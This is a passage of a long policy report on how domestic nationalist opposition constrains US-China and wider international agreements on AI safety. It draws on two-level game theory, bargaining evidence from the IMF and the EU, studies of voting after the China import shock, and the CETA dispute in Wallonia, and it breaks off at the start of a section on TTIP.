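# How nationalist backlash limits international cooperation on AI safety

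## What governments negotiate about AI safety, and what counts as nationalist backlash

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Most of the work happens inside companies and under national law. Governments also discuss it with one another, partly because some harms cross borders and partly because each worries about what its rivals will do if it holds back alone. The plans they discuss range from modest ones, such as a way to warn each other of an accident, to ambitious ones, such as a limit on how powerful new systems may become.

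Opponents at home can call any of these plans a surrender to foreigners. Similar opposition led the United Kingdom to leave the European Union. It is harder to judge whether such opposition has a comparable effect on AI, because agreements on AI safety are few, recent and mostly vague.

### Why governments look beyond their own borders

People can use a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time, over the internet from outside the country where it was built. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can copy them and run the model outside the jurisdiction of the government that regulates the developer.

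Four dangers recur in the policy documents of very different governments, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished from Forbes. Attackers could use models against power grids or nuclear command systems. Terrorists could use them to help design a pathogen or chemical weapon. Propagandists could manipulate people more precisely than they could in the past. A highly autonomous system could behave in ways its operators cannot predict or control. The piece overstates the agreement by presenting all four risks as undisputed, since it also calls the fourth the most debated. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, adds that deep mistrust between rival powers could lead one to mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

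Shared danger does not make restraint easy, because of the fear of falling behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the reasoning of people who want their country to race. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Supporters of racing expect it to give whoever controls it enough of a lead to dominate everyone else. On that belief, two rival powers face a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual restraint. Only the order of the numbers matters:

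| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when restraint on both sides would have given them 3. An agreement that each side could trust would let them both get 3.

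Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, that being first may not bring domination, and that one country's racing makes its rival more likely to race. If they are right, the payoffs in the table are wrong, and a country loses much less by holding back than it seems to. Either way, fear of being cheated has political force, because an opponent of an agreement need only persuade people that the other side will cheat to make a deal worth 3 to each country look like the outcome where their own country gets 0.

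### Five kinds of cooperation

The loosest kind of agreement is the joint statement, usually signed at a summit, in which governments name risks and principles. A government that ignores one typically faces no penalty. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety in 2023, according to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that both also signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies in 2026. In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United Nations also has a forum on AI governance, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that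 its second session is due in New York in May 2027.

An incident channel is a standing line through which one government warns another of a serious AI accident or attack. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends that Washington and Beijing learn from their militaries' regular talks on safety at sea, which the paper treats as evidence that a narrow, scheduled forum can last. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), by mid-November they had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, so there is little outside evidence that it works.

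In joint testing, governments use common methods to test models for dangerous abilities, or at least compare their methods. Several countries have set up AI safety institutes for such tests, and these institutes already work together in a network. The plan between the United States and China is more limited. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (Reuters, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. CNAS judged in 2024 that sharing test standards was politically achievable because the standards mostly concern civilian uses.

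Compute deals are cross-border agreements between governments or firms to sell the chips or build the data centres that train and run AI models. Such deals already exist and attract investment. The London policy institute Chatham House points to the Technology Prosperity Deal between the United States and Britain, and to Pax Silica, a US-led grouping built on supply-chain security and economic advantage. Safety is rarely the main motive, but these deals still matter for safety because they help determine who can build frontier models, and because a seller can make good security a condition of sale.

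The most demanding kind would limit development itself. Governments would promise not to train or release systems beyond some line, and would accept verification, which lets parties check that others keep an agreement. At the end of 2026, such limits exist only as proposals, which range from treaties that would halt the most advanced work to milder schemes. The GCSP piece describes one of the milder schemes, from a Strategic Foresight Group report. This scheme would apply heightened scrutiny to systems that were trained with more than roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and also show abilities well beyond earlier models. Developers would test for the four dangers before release. The piece also suggests that they report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

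Even supporters of US-China cooperation would leave hard limits on AI until later. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* puts red lines and release restrictions on the agenda "eventually", after a gradual process of building confidence.

Cheap promises, then, are plentiful and expensive ones are missing. Nationalist backlash would produce that pattern. So would several other things.

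### What nationalist backlash means

In this report, nationalist backlash means organised domestic opposition to an international commitment on the ground that it gives foreigners power, wealth or advantage at the nation's expense. This excludes people who only tell a pollster that they dislike a deal, rival governments that object to it, and critics who find it too weak or a waste of money.

The definition draws on two strands of political science but differs from both. In *Conceptualising backlash politics*, Alter and Zürn (2020) say backlash must have three elements: the aim of returning to an earlier social condition, goals or tactics extraordinary enough to challenge the accepted ways of doing politics, and entry into mainstream public debate. Nostalgia, emotional appeals, taboo breaking and the reshaping of institutions often accompany backlash and accelerate it.

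The third requirement suits AI well because it separates a public fight from a complaint inside a ministry. The first requirement, a backward-looking aim, is harder to apply. Someone who wants to leave the European Union can point to a time before membership, but AI governance has no old order to restore, and opponents of an AI agreement are usually defending a freedom their country still has. Applied strictly, Alter and Zürn's test would exclude much of the opposition that matters here, so the working definition drops the first requirement.

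Walter (2021), in *The Backlash Against Globalization*, defines backlash more broadly, as a significant decrease in public, partisan or policy support for globalisation. This breadth suits a survey of a whole field. But under this definition, a government's withdrawal from an agreement counts as backlash, so using backlash to explain the withdrawal is circular. Treating opposition separately from the government's decision avoids this problem.

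Walter compared survey answers from 15 countries in 1995, 2003 and 2013 and found no large swing against globalisation, but political behaviour did change. Parties hostile to European integration, and parties of the radical right, won growing shares of the vote from the 1990s. By the 2010s, party manifestos contained as many negative statements about globalisation as positive ones, and voters rejected international cooperation in half of the referendums on it. Walter attributes this to politicisation, in which parties and campaigners made an issue of doubts that many voters had long held.

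Her evidence concerns trade, immigration and international organisations, and the surveys end well before polling on frontier AI began. But if the same mechanism applies here, an AI agreement could run into serious trouble without any change in public opinion, as long as someone has a reason to organise a sceptical minority.

### Other reasons a government might refuse

Chatham House calls cooperation on AI "near impossible" and attributes this to US-China rivalry, weak international institutions, the power of private companies and a decline in shared facts and values. Nationalist voters have almost no part in its explanation. Any claim that backlash limits cooperation therefore needs support case by case, especially against three other explanations.

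Strategic distrust is a government's belief that a rival will cheat or gain more, whatever its public thinks. Chatham House says that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the two countries went more than two years without an official AI dialogue after May 2024. Strategic distrust is recognizable because a distrustful government softens its refusal when inspection becomes more reliable or less intrusive, while opponents who object to being bound by foreigners at all have no reason to soften theirs.

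Industry lobbying can be harder to spot, because companies borrow the language of national rivalry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opposed certain rules, including some on copyrighted training material, by arguing that they would hurt the United States in a race with China. The telltale sign of lobbying is opposition to similar domestic rules, which give foreigners no authority. A company that fights a domestic testing requirement as hard as an international one probably objects to the testing itself. Chatham House describes a European case in which France and Germany cited competitiveness and succeeded in weakening the EU AI Act's requirements for foundation models (large general-purpose systems).

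Sometimes a leader does not want the agreement. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, as The Manila Times reported in *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Reuters adds that in September he agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. The motive sounds nationalist, but a president's own view is not organised opposition to him. A leader acting on such a view takes the position before any campaign exists and keeps it when supporters are indifferent.

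In a case of backlash, by contrast, a government retreats from terms it had accepted, or was ready to accept, after a public campaign against them, even though neither the terms nor the other side's conduct has changed.

None of these signs is conclusive. The hardest case to identify is a leader who never proposes an agreement because they expect an outcry, since from outside they look the same as a leader who never wanted one. Private records can sometimes distinguish the two, as can comparing what a government agrees to quietly with what it agrees to in public. The causes also overlap. A company may pay for the campaign that frightens legislators, and a government may cite public anger to excuse a refusal it had already decided on.

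### From a commitment to a broken agreement

When backlash damages cooperation, a commitment first becomes visible and someone frames it as a loss to the nation. The opposition then gains leverage, and the government blocks the agreement, reshapes it or later drops it.

Suppose two governments agree that each may send experts to test the other's frontier models before release. Few people hear of the arrangement while it sits in a technical annex, until a leak, a summit photograph or a hearing draws attention to it. At this stage there can be little for opponents to attack. For example, the Chinese statement announcing the US-China incident channel was one page long and light on details, according to ABC News.

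Visibility alone does little harm. The public could hear the testing arrangement described as a safety measure, like aircraft inspection, or as foreign agents examining the nation's most valuable technology. Walter cites research in which political elites mobilise sceptical voters with messages against globalisation, and in which media coverage focused on its costs feeds the backlash. She also finds that politicisation can create support for cooperation, so exposure does not determine which description the public accepts.

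Angry opponents then need a way to affect the arrangement, such as a vote in the legislature, a committee that controls a budget, a court, a review of foreign investment or an approaching election. An unpopular arrangement that needs no further approval can survive for years, while a mildly unpopular one can fail quickly if a few determined opponents control a step it has to pass. This leverage can also affect governments before anyone uses it. Walter reports that governments facing sceptical publics often negotiate more cautiously with other countries, which makes joint decisions harder to reach.

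Some outcomes are easier to observe than others. A blocked agreement leaves a rejected text. A reshaped agreement may leave only a weaker version, with an exchange of written summaries in place of the foreign testers, and no public record of what the negotiators gave up. A government may drop an agreement long after signing it. Walter notes that in 2017 and again in 2019, governments ended more international investment agreements than they signed.

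The sequence can also stop partway. In their concluding article, Alter and Zürn write that backlash politics can end in three ways: it can peter out, harden into a lasting political division, or succeed in bringing back an earlier order. Concessions do not reliably make it peter out. Walter warns that policies meant to calm opponents can make the issue more prominent and politicise it further, so a government that waters down its testing agreement may see the weaker version attacked too.

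## How domestic opposition limits what a government can sign

How much room negotiators have to begin with determines whether opponents at home can block an agreement or only weaken it. Political scientists usually describe that room using the two-level game, a model introduced in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988). Putnam started from a 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, the United States to lift controls on domestic oil prices, and Japan to aim for faster growth. Each promise faced strong opposition at home. Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but could not get it through alone. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, privately favoured the stimulus but pretended to be reluctant until the end.

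### Two tables

In a two-level game, the negotiator bargains with foreign governments (Putnam's Level I) and with the people at home whose approval the deal needs (Level II). Putnam calls this approval ratification, and it includes both a formal vote in a legislature and anything else an agreement needs in order to take effect. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund (IMF) an austerity programme and the labour unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. An AI company could also block ratification by refusing to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Dictatorships and monarchies need ratification too. Japan's military, for example, had a special say in whether the country ratified the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

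A country's win-set is every version of an agreement that would win approval at home. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap, because both must ratify the same text. If one legislature amends it, the negotiators have to go back to the other side.

Ratifiers choose between the proposed text and no agreement. The less they mind having no agreement, the fewer versions they will accept. Putnam expects large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to have smaller win-sets for this reason. Similarly, someone who thinks the dangers of AI are remote sees little harm in failed talks and will accept only terms that require almost no concessions, while someone who fears a catastrophe will accept a good deal of foreign inspection to avoid it.

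### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Countries A and B are negotiating over x, the percentage of large AI training runs in each country that foreign inspectors may examine. A's ratifiers will accept anything from 20 to 60. Below 20 they think B could cheat too easily, and above 60 they fear inspectors would expose A's secrets. B's ratifiers worry more about cheating and accept 40 to 90. Within the range both sides could ratify, 40 to 60, A's negotiators want x as low as possible and B's want it as high as possible. For simplicity, assume they agree on the midpoint.

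| | A accepts | B accepts | Possible deals | Likely x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the backlash | 20 to 60 | 40 to 90 | 40 to 60 | 50 |
| Mild backlash in A | 20 to 45 | 40 to 90 | 40 to 45 | 42.5 |
| Strong backlash in A | 20 to 35 | 40 to 90 | none | no deal |

Suppose a campaign against foreign spies in country A lowers the most its ratifiers will accept from 60 to 45. A's negotiators can then truthfully tell country B that 50 would be rejected at home. B prefers 42.5 to no deal, so it concedes, and the opposition has won A better terms. If the campaign instead lowers A's limit to 35, no figure could be ratified in both countries. Both leaders might privately prefer 38 to no deal, but neither could get it ratified.

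The claim that domestic constraints can help a negotiator is known as Schelling's conjecture, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". American officials used the tactic in the 1970s when they warned Panama that a new canal treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. Schelling also recognized that a negotiator who cannot change position may be demanding more than the other side can concede.

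Campaigners against a deal rarely know the other country's limit, and some would be glad to push past it. A result of 42.5 is better for A in the sense that A opens fewer of its training runs to foreigners, but if inspection is what stops either country from secretly building something dangerous, both are less safe at 42.5 than at 50. Opposition could also raise x, if hardliners insisted on seeing more of the rival's work and so raised the minimum A would accept.

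### Promises that governments cannot keep

In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, governments cheat because they gain by it, which Putnam calls voluntary defection. Involuntary defection happens when a government intends to keep its promise but cannot because ratification fails. Suppose A signs at 55, believing its ratifiers will accept up to 60, and a backlash then lowers their limit to 45. The legislature rejects the agreement, and A has defected involuntarily. If the legislature had approved 55 and A's government had then hidden training runs from the inspectors, the defection would have been voluntary.

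Putnam's historical example of involuntary defection is the American Selling Price, a customs rule. US negotiators agreed to abolish it in the Kennedy Round of trade talks, but Congress would not approve the change.

Deliberate cheating and failure to win domestic approval need different remedies. Better inspection deters cheating but doesn't help a government that has lost a vote at home. Other countries may struggle to tell the two apart, and a government that has cheated may blame its legislature. Fear of involuntary defection, in which a government can't deliver what it promised, also hinders cooperation. Putnam writes that in the mid-1980s German officials doubted that Ronald Reagan could deliver any promise to cut the US budget deficit, however sincere he was, and that this doubt was a main obstacle to economic coordination. A government that doubts its partner's ability to deliver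 will also ask for more in return, which makes it harder to win support for the deal in the partner's country.

### When several bodies must agree

A veto player is a person or body whose refusal stops a decision. If an agreement needs the consent of several veto players, the country's win-set contains only the terms that all of them accept. Suppose A's legislature accepts 20 to 60, as before, but its intelligence agency also has a veto and accepts 10 to 45. A's win-set is then 20 to 45, the same as after the mild backlash, though the legislature has not changed its position.

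Requiring more approvals also quickly lowers an agreement's chances. If four veto players each have an 80% chance of approving it and decide independently, the chance that all four approve is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If a campaign against the agreement lowers each chance to 60%, the combined chance falls to about 13%. Real decisions are seldom independent, and the calculation fits a divided government better than a united one. When one party controls all four bodies, they tend to approve together, so the true figure may be closer to 80% than to 41%.

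Responsibility for AI looks divided in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* (2026) lists the Treasury, the State Department, the National Security Agency and half a dozen other bodies that could contribute, and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or diplomacy with China on AI risk. The people who know most about testing models often lack the authority to make decisions, which belongs to people who know less. China has a similar problem with a different structure. Not every body with a stake has a veto, but when nobody is clearly responsible for a decision, it is hard for a foreign negotiator to know whose approval counts.

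### How win-sets move

The worked example treats each win-set as fixed and known. In practice both sides try to change them, and neither sees the other's clearly.

Leaders can buy support, as Jimmy Carter's White House tried to do by offering public works projects to wavering senators during the fight over the Panama Canal. A popular leader can also win over people who dislike the terms. Publicity is a riskier way to build support. Putnam argues that politicising an issue often draws in people who care less about the cost of having no agreement, which shrinks the win-set. He thinks this happened on both sides of the canal talks, and gives it as one reason why diplomats value secrecy. The politicisation that Walter describes could shrink the win-set for an AI agreement in the same way.

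Foreign pressure can raise or lower domestic support for an agreement. At Bonn it strengthened the minorities who already wanted what foreigners were asking for, and a demand from B for more inspection might likewise please A's own safety researchers. But pressure can also provoke a backlash, which Putnam thinks is more likely when the public sees its source as an adversary. By that reasoning, open lobbying for an AI agreement by Beijing could hurt its chances in Washington more than the same lobbying by London.

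The effect of domestic opposition also depends on what people disagree about. If everyone at home wants the same thing from foreign governments and they differ only in how much they will risk to get it, the opposition comes from hawks and mostly hinders agreement. Putnam suspects that the general belief that domestic politics harms cooperation comes from cases like this. At Bonn, by contrast, each country was divided over the policy itself, and some people in each supported what foreign governments were demanding. A domestic argument over AI resembles the hawkish cases if it is only about how much to concede to a rival, but a foreign negotiator may find allies if it also divides people who fear the technology from people who want to build it quickly.

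A leader can also be the obstacle to an agreement. Putnam argues that Woodrow Wilson blocked a version of the Versailles Treaty that the Senate would probably have passed.

Because negotiators know more than outsiders about politics in their own countries, they can gain by exaggerating the opposition there. With the original ranges of 20 to 60 for A and 40 to 90 for B, any figure from 40 to 60 would pass in both countries. But if A claims that it cannot go above 45 and B claims that it cannot go below 50, the talks may collapse. Such mistakes are easy to make even between governments on good terms, as at Bonn, where the negotiators usually misjudged one another's domestic politics.

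### Audience costs

An audience cost is the support a leader loses at home by backing down from a public position. Suppose A's leader tells a rally that foreigners will never inspect more than a third of the country's training runs. Signing a treaty that allows 45 percent would break that promise. A's legislature might still accept 45 percent, but the leader may be unwilling to propose it. In that case, A's ceiling has in effect fallen to 33 percent, which is lower than anything B's ratifiers would approve.

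Some leaders deliberately make public pledges that are hard to retreat from, because a foreign government that can see how much a retreat would hurt them at home has more reason to believe they won't back down. Some political scientists think democracies gain most from this tactic, since their voters can more easily punish a leader who does. Putnam notes that denouncing a foreign country to show resolve may change attitudes at home for good, so that people later reject the compromise the leader wanted. Audience costs can also hold an agreement in place, because a leader who has publicly championed a deal loses support by abandoning it. Much therefore depends on which promise the leader made first, and a campaign that extracts pledges from candidates before talks begin has an advantage over one that starts after the signing.

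### Does opposition really improve the terms?

Theorists disagree about when Schelling's conjecture should hold. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, notes that a smaller win-set may rule out good outcomes for the negotiator along with bad ones. If A's leader privately wanted x at 55, for example, a ceiling of 45 would rule that out. His model still supports the conjecture quite broadly, even where the ratifiers would prefer any deal to none, because they can turn down an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one. The exceptions are extreme cases where negotiators are very impatient and the gains are hard to divide.

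Evidence from IMF lending supports Schelling's conjecture that domestic opposition can strengthen a government's bargaining position. *International Negotiations and Domestic Politics* (Caraway, Rickard and Anner, 2012) examines IMF programmes from 1980 to 2000 and finds that democracies with stronger labour movements received less intrusive conditions on jobs, wages and social benefits. *International negotiations in the shadow of national elections* (Rickard and Caraway, 2014) finds that governments facing an imminent election also got easier terms on labour reform. Both studies are good tests in one respect, because they compare the actual text of loan conditions. But the IMF has no voters of its own, whereas two rival powers negotiating over AI would both have hardliners at home. Most formal models of the conjecture constrain only one side. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic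 Constraints* (Tarar, 2001) models constraints on both, and a version of Schelling's advantage survives when one side's constraint is high and the other's is lower. This gives little reason to expect the advantage when both governments face strong opposition.

Most of the other tests come from the European Union, partly because its members bargain so often. König and Slapin (2004), in *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, compared what each government wanted from the talks on the 1997 Amsterdam Treaty with what the treaty finally contained. Governments did best when their parliaments were moderately more sceptical of integration than they were. Highly divided governments did poorly. This matches the worked example, where a ceiling of 45 helps A but a ceiling of 35 does not.

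Denmark came closest to getting what it wanted. Its government needed five-sixths of parliament or a referendum to ratify, and the other negotiators remembered that Danish voters had rejected the previous treaty, Maastricht, in 1992. But the finding about moderate division rests on very few countries, mainly Denmark, Austria and Finland. Denmark may also have wanted roughly what the others were going to agree on anyway. Sophie Meunier of Princeton and her co-authors apply the argument to the EU as a whole, crediting its frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the constraints its own institutions place on its negotiators.

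In everyday EU lawmaking, the bargaining advantage from domestic constraints largely disappears. *Bargaining Power in the European Union* (Schneider, Finke and Bailer 2010) examines 162 disputed issues in 66 legislative proposals. Experts placed each party's position and the final outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. A standard bargaining model based only on the parties' positions missed the outcome by about 21 points on average. Adding domestic constraints, measured by the powers of each national parliament's EU affairs committee and its distance from the government, raised the error to almost 23 points. The most accurate model, with an error of 19.5 points, left out those constraints and included how much each party cared about the issue. The researchers suggest that constraints in different countries tend to cancel each other out.

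*Nash versus Schelling* (Bailer and Schneider, 2006), an earlier test, found much the same result. It also describes what constrained governments can get in practice. When the EU proposed in 1999 to allow vegetable fats other than cocoa butter in chocolate, the Belgian and French governments fought the directive under pressure from their chocolate makers, having already delayed it for years. The directive eventually passed with an added rule that the vegetable fats must come from developing countries.

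Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that studies of treaty negotiations support the conjecture better than their own study of ordinary legislation does. The most likely reason is that a treaty has to pass a separate vote at home, which makes it believable when a government warns that its parliament will refuse. An EU directive does not need such a vote, and European governments usually have a parliamentary majority anyway. If that is right, a government could use domestic opposition to get better terms in a treaty on AI inspections, but would gain little from it in routine talks, such as those on a common format for reporting test results.

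### Talks that never begin

All these tests compare the terms of agreements that governments actually reached. They cannot count the negotiations that opposition prevented.

Putnam notes that talks can end without any vote when leaders expect rejection at home. The American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted an arms-for-hostages deal in the 1980s, but the negotiations collapsed as soon as the public found out. He also expects leaders to put forward fewer agreements when winning approval would use up a lot of their political capital. If negotiators knew exactly which agreements each side would approve at home, they would never submit a text that was going to lose, so rejected treaties come from misjudgement.

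Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government could have negotiated ten AI agreements. Its leaders expect six to be rejected at home, so they never open talks on those. They sign the other four, and ratifiers approve three. Domestic opposition has stopped seven of the ten agreements, but the public record shows only one failure in four, which makes the opposition look like a modest problem. The record would look the same if distrust of the other country had stopped the six that were never negotiated.

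## What trade agreements show about the causes of backlash

The two-level game explains how domestic opposition affects a negotiation, but not what causes the opposition. Trade is the best area for studying those causes. Governments have signed hundreds of trade agreements, and foreign competition hurts some towns far more than others, so researchers can compare hard-hit towns with the rest.

Much of this research is about competition from China, whose share of manufactured imports into Western Europe rose from about 1% in 1988 to about 7% in 2007. If losing out to foreigners turns people against international commitments, regions that made the same goods as China should have moved furthest towards nationalist parties.

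### Telling imports apart from other troubles

A textile town may turn to nationalists for reasons that have nothing to do with imports. Machines may have replaced its workers, or its young people may have left. Colantone and Stanig (2017), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, therefore measured each region's exposure using the mix of jobs it had before most of the rise in Chinese imports. Their formula, which economists first used for the United States, is:

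*Import shock in a region = the sum, over all manufacturing industries, of (the industry's initial share of the region's jobs) × (the growth in Chinese imports per worker in that industry)*

As an invented example, suppose two regions each have 20% of their workers in factories. One makes only textiles and the other only processed food. Chinese imports grow by €2,000 per textile worker and €100 per food worker. Averaged over all workers, the import shock is 0.2 × 2,000 = €400 per worker in the textile region and 0.2 × 100 = €20 in the food region. A general decline of manufacturing would affect both regions equally, so a difference in how they vote suggests that imports affected the vote.

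Two problems remain. When people have more money to spend, imports rise and contented voters stay with mainstream parties, which hides some of the effect of imports on voting. Governments may also lobby to protect industries in places whose votes they value, which exaggerates the effect. To avoid both problems, Colantone and Stanig used Chinese exports to the United States as an instrumental variable. They predicted from those exports how much European imports from China would grow in each industry, and used only the predicted growth in their estimates. A boom in France, or a French minister's lobbying in Brussels, has little effect on what Americans buy from China, while rising productivity in Chinese factories increases exports to both markets.

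Colantone and Stanig also compared regions only within the same country and the same election, so a popular leader or a national scandal cannot explain the differences. The method would still give wrong results if demand for the same goods rose in Europe and America together, or if textile regions were already moving towards nationalists for some other reason. To check the second possibility, they allowed for separate trends linked to a region's initial make-up, such as its share of low-skilled workers or foreign-born residents, and still found the effect.

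### What the import studies found

Across 76 elections in 15 countries, voters in regions more exposed to Chinese imports moved towards nationalist and right-wing parties. A region at the 75th percentile of exposure gave the radical right about 0.7 percentage points more of the vote than a region at the 25th. The difference is small, but these parties averaged only 5% of the vote. Service workers and public employees, who do not compete directly with Chinese imports, turned to the radical right about as much as other people in the same region. Political scientists call it sociotropic voting when people respond to how their community is doing as well as to their own finances.

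Colantone and Stanig (2018), in *Global Competition and Brexit*, applied the same method to Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. In their 2016 working paper, which compares 167 regions, support for Leave was about two percentage points higher where the import shock was one standard deviation larger. The Gwent Valleys in Wales had a much larger shock than the area around Cardiff. The model predicts a gap in Leave support of four and a half points between them, but the real gap was 16 points, so imports explain only part of the difference.

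Many Leave campaigners promised more free trade, and the imports that had hurt some British regions came from China. People in those regions who voted Leave were therefore voting against a commitment at most loosely connected to what had hurt them. Colantone and Stanig leave open whether these voters were rejecting the EU, punishing the government or objecting to immigration. Regions with more immigrants did not vote more heavily for Leave, except where the immigrants came from countries that had recently joined the EU. Yet people in regions hit harder by imports held more negative views of immigration, regardless of how many immigrants lived nearby.

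*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to predict how exposed US districts were to Chinese import competition. Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican to the House of Representatives rose by about 12 percentage points more in a highly exposed district than in a less exposed one. The gains went to the party's conservative wing, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats. Republicans won more of the close races but not a larger share of the vote overall. In counties where most residents were not white, exposure helped liberal Democrats. The researchers call their evidence "strong though not definitive", and several of the estimates are only just statistically significant at the 10% level.

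Electing more conservatives changes who votes on ratifying agreements, though it is not the same as rejecting one. Autor and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Feigenbaum and Hall, which found that import competition made members of Congress more likely to vote for protectionist bills. The effect was equally large in safe Democratic and safe Republican seats, and about twice as large in competitive ones. Autor and colleagues also cite work finding that legislators from hard-hit districts were more willing to back foreign-policy bills that rebuked China. The electoral reaction was slow, with Republican gains appearing only in 2010, nine years after China joined the World Trade Organization.

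### Economic loss or lost status

A rival explanation is that voters were defending their standing more than their income. Mutz (2018), in *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote*, followed the same Americans from 2012 to 2016. Status threat is the fear that a dominant group is losing its place, which Mutz applies both to traditionally high-status Americans, whose majority is shrinking, and to the country's position in the world. She tracked changes in people's finances and employment, their views of trade and how threatened they felt by China. Changes in perceived status threat, unlike changes in personal hardship, were associated with switching to Donald Trump.

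Morgan (2018) reanalysed Mutz's data in *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote* and disagreed with her, arguing that her single-year surveys cannot separate status threat from economic interests. Morgan also argued that her repeated interviews are consistent with economic interests mattering at least as much as status threat. Mutz defended her analysis in *Response to Morgan* (2018).

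Much of the dispute is about how to interpret survey answers. Someone who tells an interviewer that China is a threat may be thinking of the local factory or of America's rank among nations. Fiorina (2024), a political scientist at the Hoover Institution, uses the exchange as an example of how researchers can classify the same variable as either cultural or economic. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Status* (Political Violence at Glance, 2018) points out that Mutz's article ignores a third possibility, that voters see China as a military danger.

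*Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support*, a later study, notes that Mutz measured changes in people's circumstances within one election cycle and so could not detect the effect of a long decline. The surge in Chinese imports was largely over by 2010. A worker whose plant closed in 2004 and who never found a comparable job would show no new hardship between 2012 and 2016, and would count as evidence against the economic explanation. The import studies follow places over many years but cannot show what individual voters had in mind. Autor and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate competition for resources from a shift in group identity.

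Economic loss and group identity are most likely stages of one process. Economic damage to a place makes its residents think of themselves more as members of a nation or an ethnic group, and politicians then appeal to that identity. James Bisbee's research, discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Did Chinese Trade Competition Increase Nativism and Elect Trump?*, fits this pattern. People who lived near businesses hit by Chinese competition became more negative about trade, and also about immigration and American global leadership.

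Survey experiments from mid-2025 suggest that campaigners mostly draw on existing nationalist feelings rather than create them. In *Why Mercantilism?*, Zhang and Zu (2025) surveyed about 2,500 people in the United States and a similar number in China, giving them different reasons for wanting a trade surplus, including jobs, security and national prestige. None of the reasons changed the trade balance people wanted. In both countries, people with stronger nationalist feelings wanted a larger surplus and fewer imports, while their risk of poverty made almost no difference. These last results are correlations, so they do not show where the nationalism came from.

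### How Wallonia held up the agreement with Canada

The people who fought trade agreements hardest were often not the people imports had hurt, which differs from the pattern in the voting studies.

The EU and Canada finished negotiating their Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) in 2014. Its most disputed part let foreign investors bring claims against governments before special tribunals instead of national courts. After protests, the two sides replaced the original panels of arbitrators with a permanent tribunal and an appeal body in early 2016. That July the European Commission, under pressure from national governments, agreed to treat CETA as a "mixed" agreement, which needs approval from every member state as well as the EU. This added dozens of bodies that could block it. Belgium's federal government, for example, could not sign such an agreement without the consent of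 the country's regions.

In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, Belgium's French-speaking south, told the regional government to refuse consent to the EU's trade agreement with Canada. Wallonia has about 3.6 million people, and the EU then had more than 500 million. Paul Magnette, the region's Socialist leader, objected to the agreement's investor tribunals and wanted stronger protection for farmers and public services. The Canadian trade minister walked out of talks with him, and the signing summit planned for 27 October did not take place. Belgium's governments reached a compromise that day, and the EU and Canada signed on 30 October.

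Wallonia won declarations about how to interpret the treaty and a promise that Belgium would ask the EU's highest court whether the tribunals were lawful, but the treaty text did not change. The court ruled in 2019 that they were lawful. Most of CETA has applied provisionally since September 2017, but the tribunals cannot start work until every member state ratifies. Opposition delayed the signing by only three days but put the most disputed clause on hold for years.

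The import studies do not explain Wallonia's resistance to CETA well. The region's coal and steel industries had long been in decline, but Canada was a minor trading partner and nobody feared a surge in Canadian steel imports. Party politics explains the timing better. Magnette's Socialists were in opposition at the federal level, where a centre-right coalition backed CETA, and they were losing voters to a party on their left. It is also unclear whether the resistance was nationalist backlash. The complaint that foreign companies would gain power over Belgian law fits the definition, but Magnette presented it as a defence of democratic regulation and said he favoured trade.

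### The protests against TTIP

The Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) was a larger agreement that the EU and the United States began negotiating in July 2013. Tariffs between them were already low, so the talks focused on regulation, such as whether each side would accept the other's safety tests.

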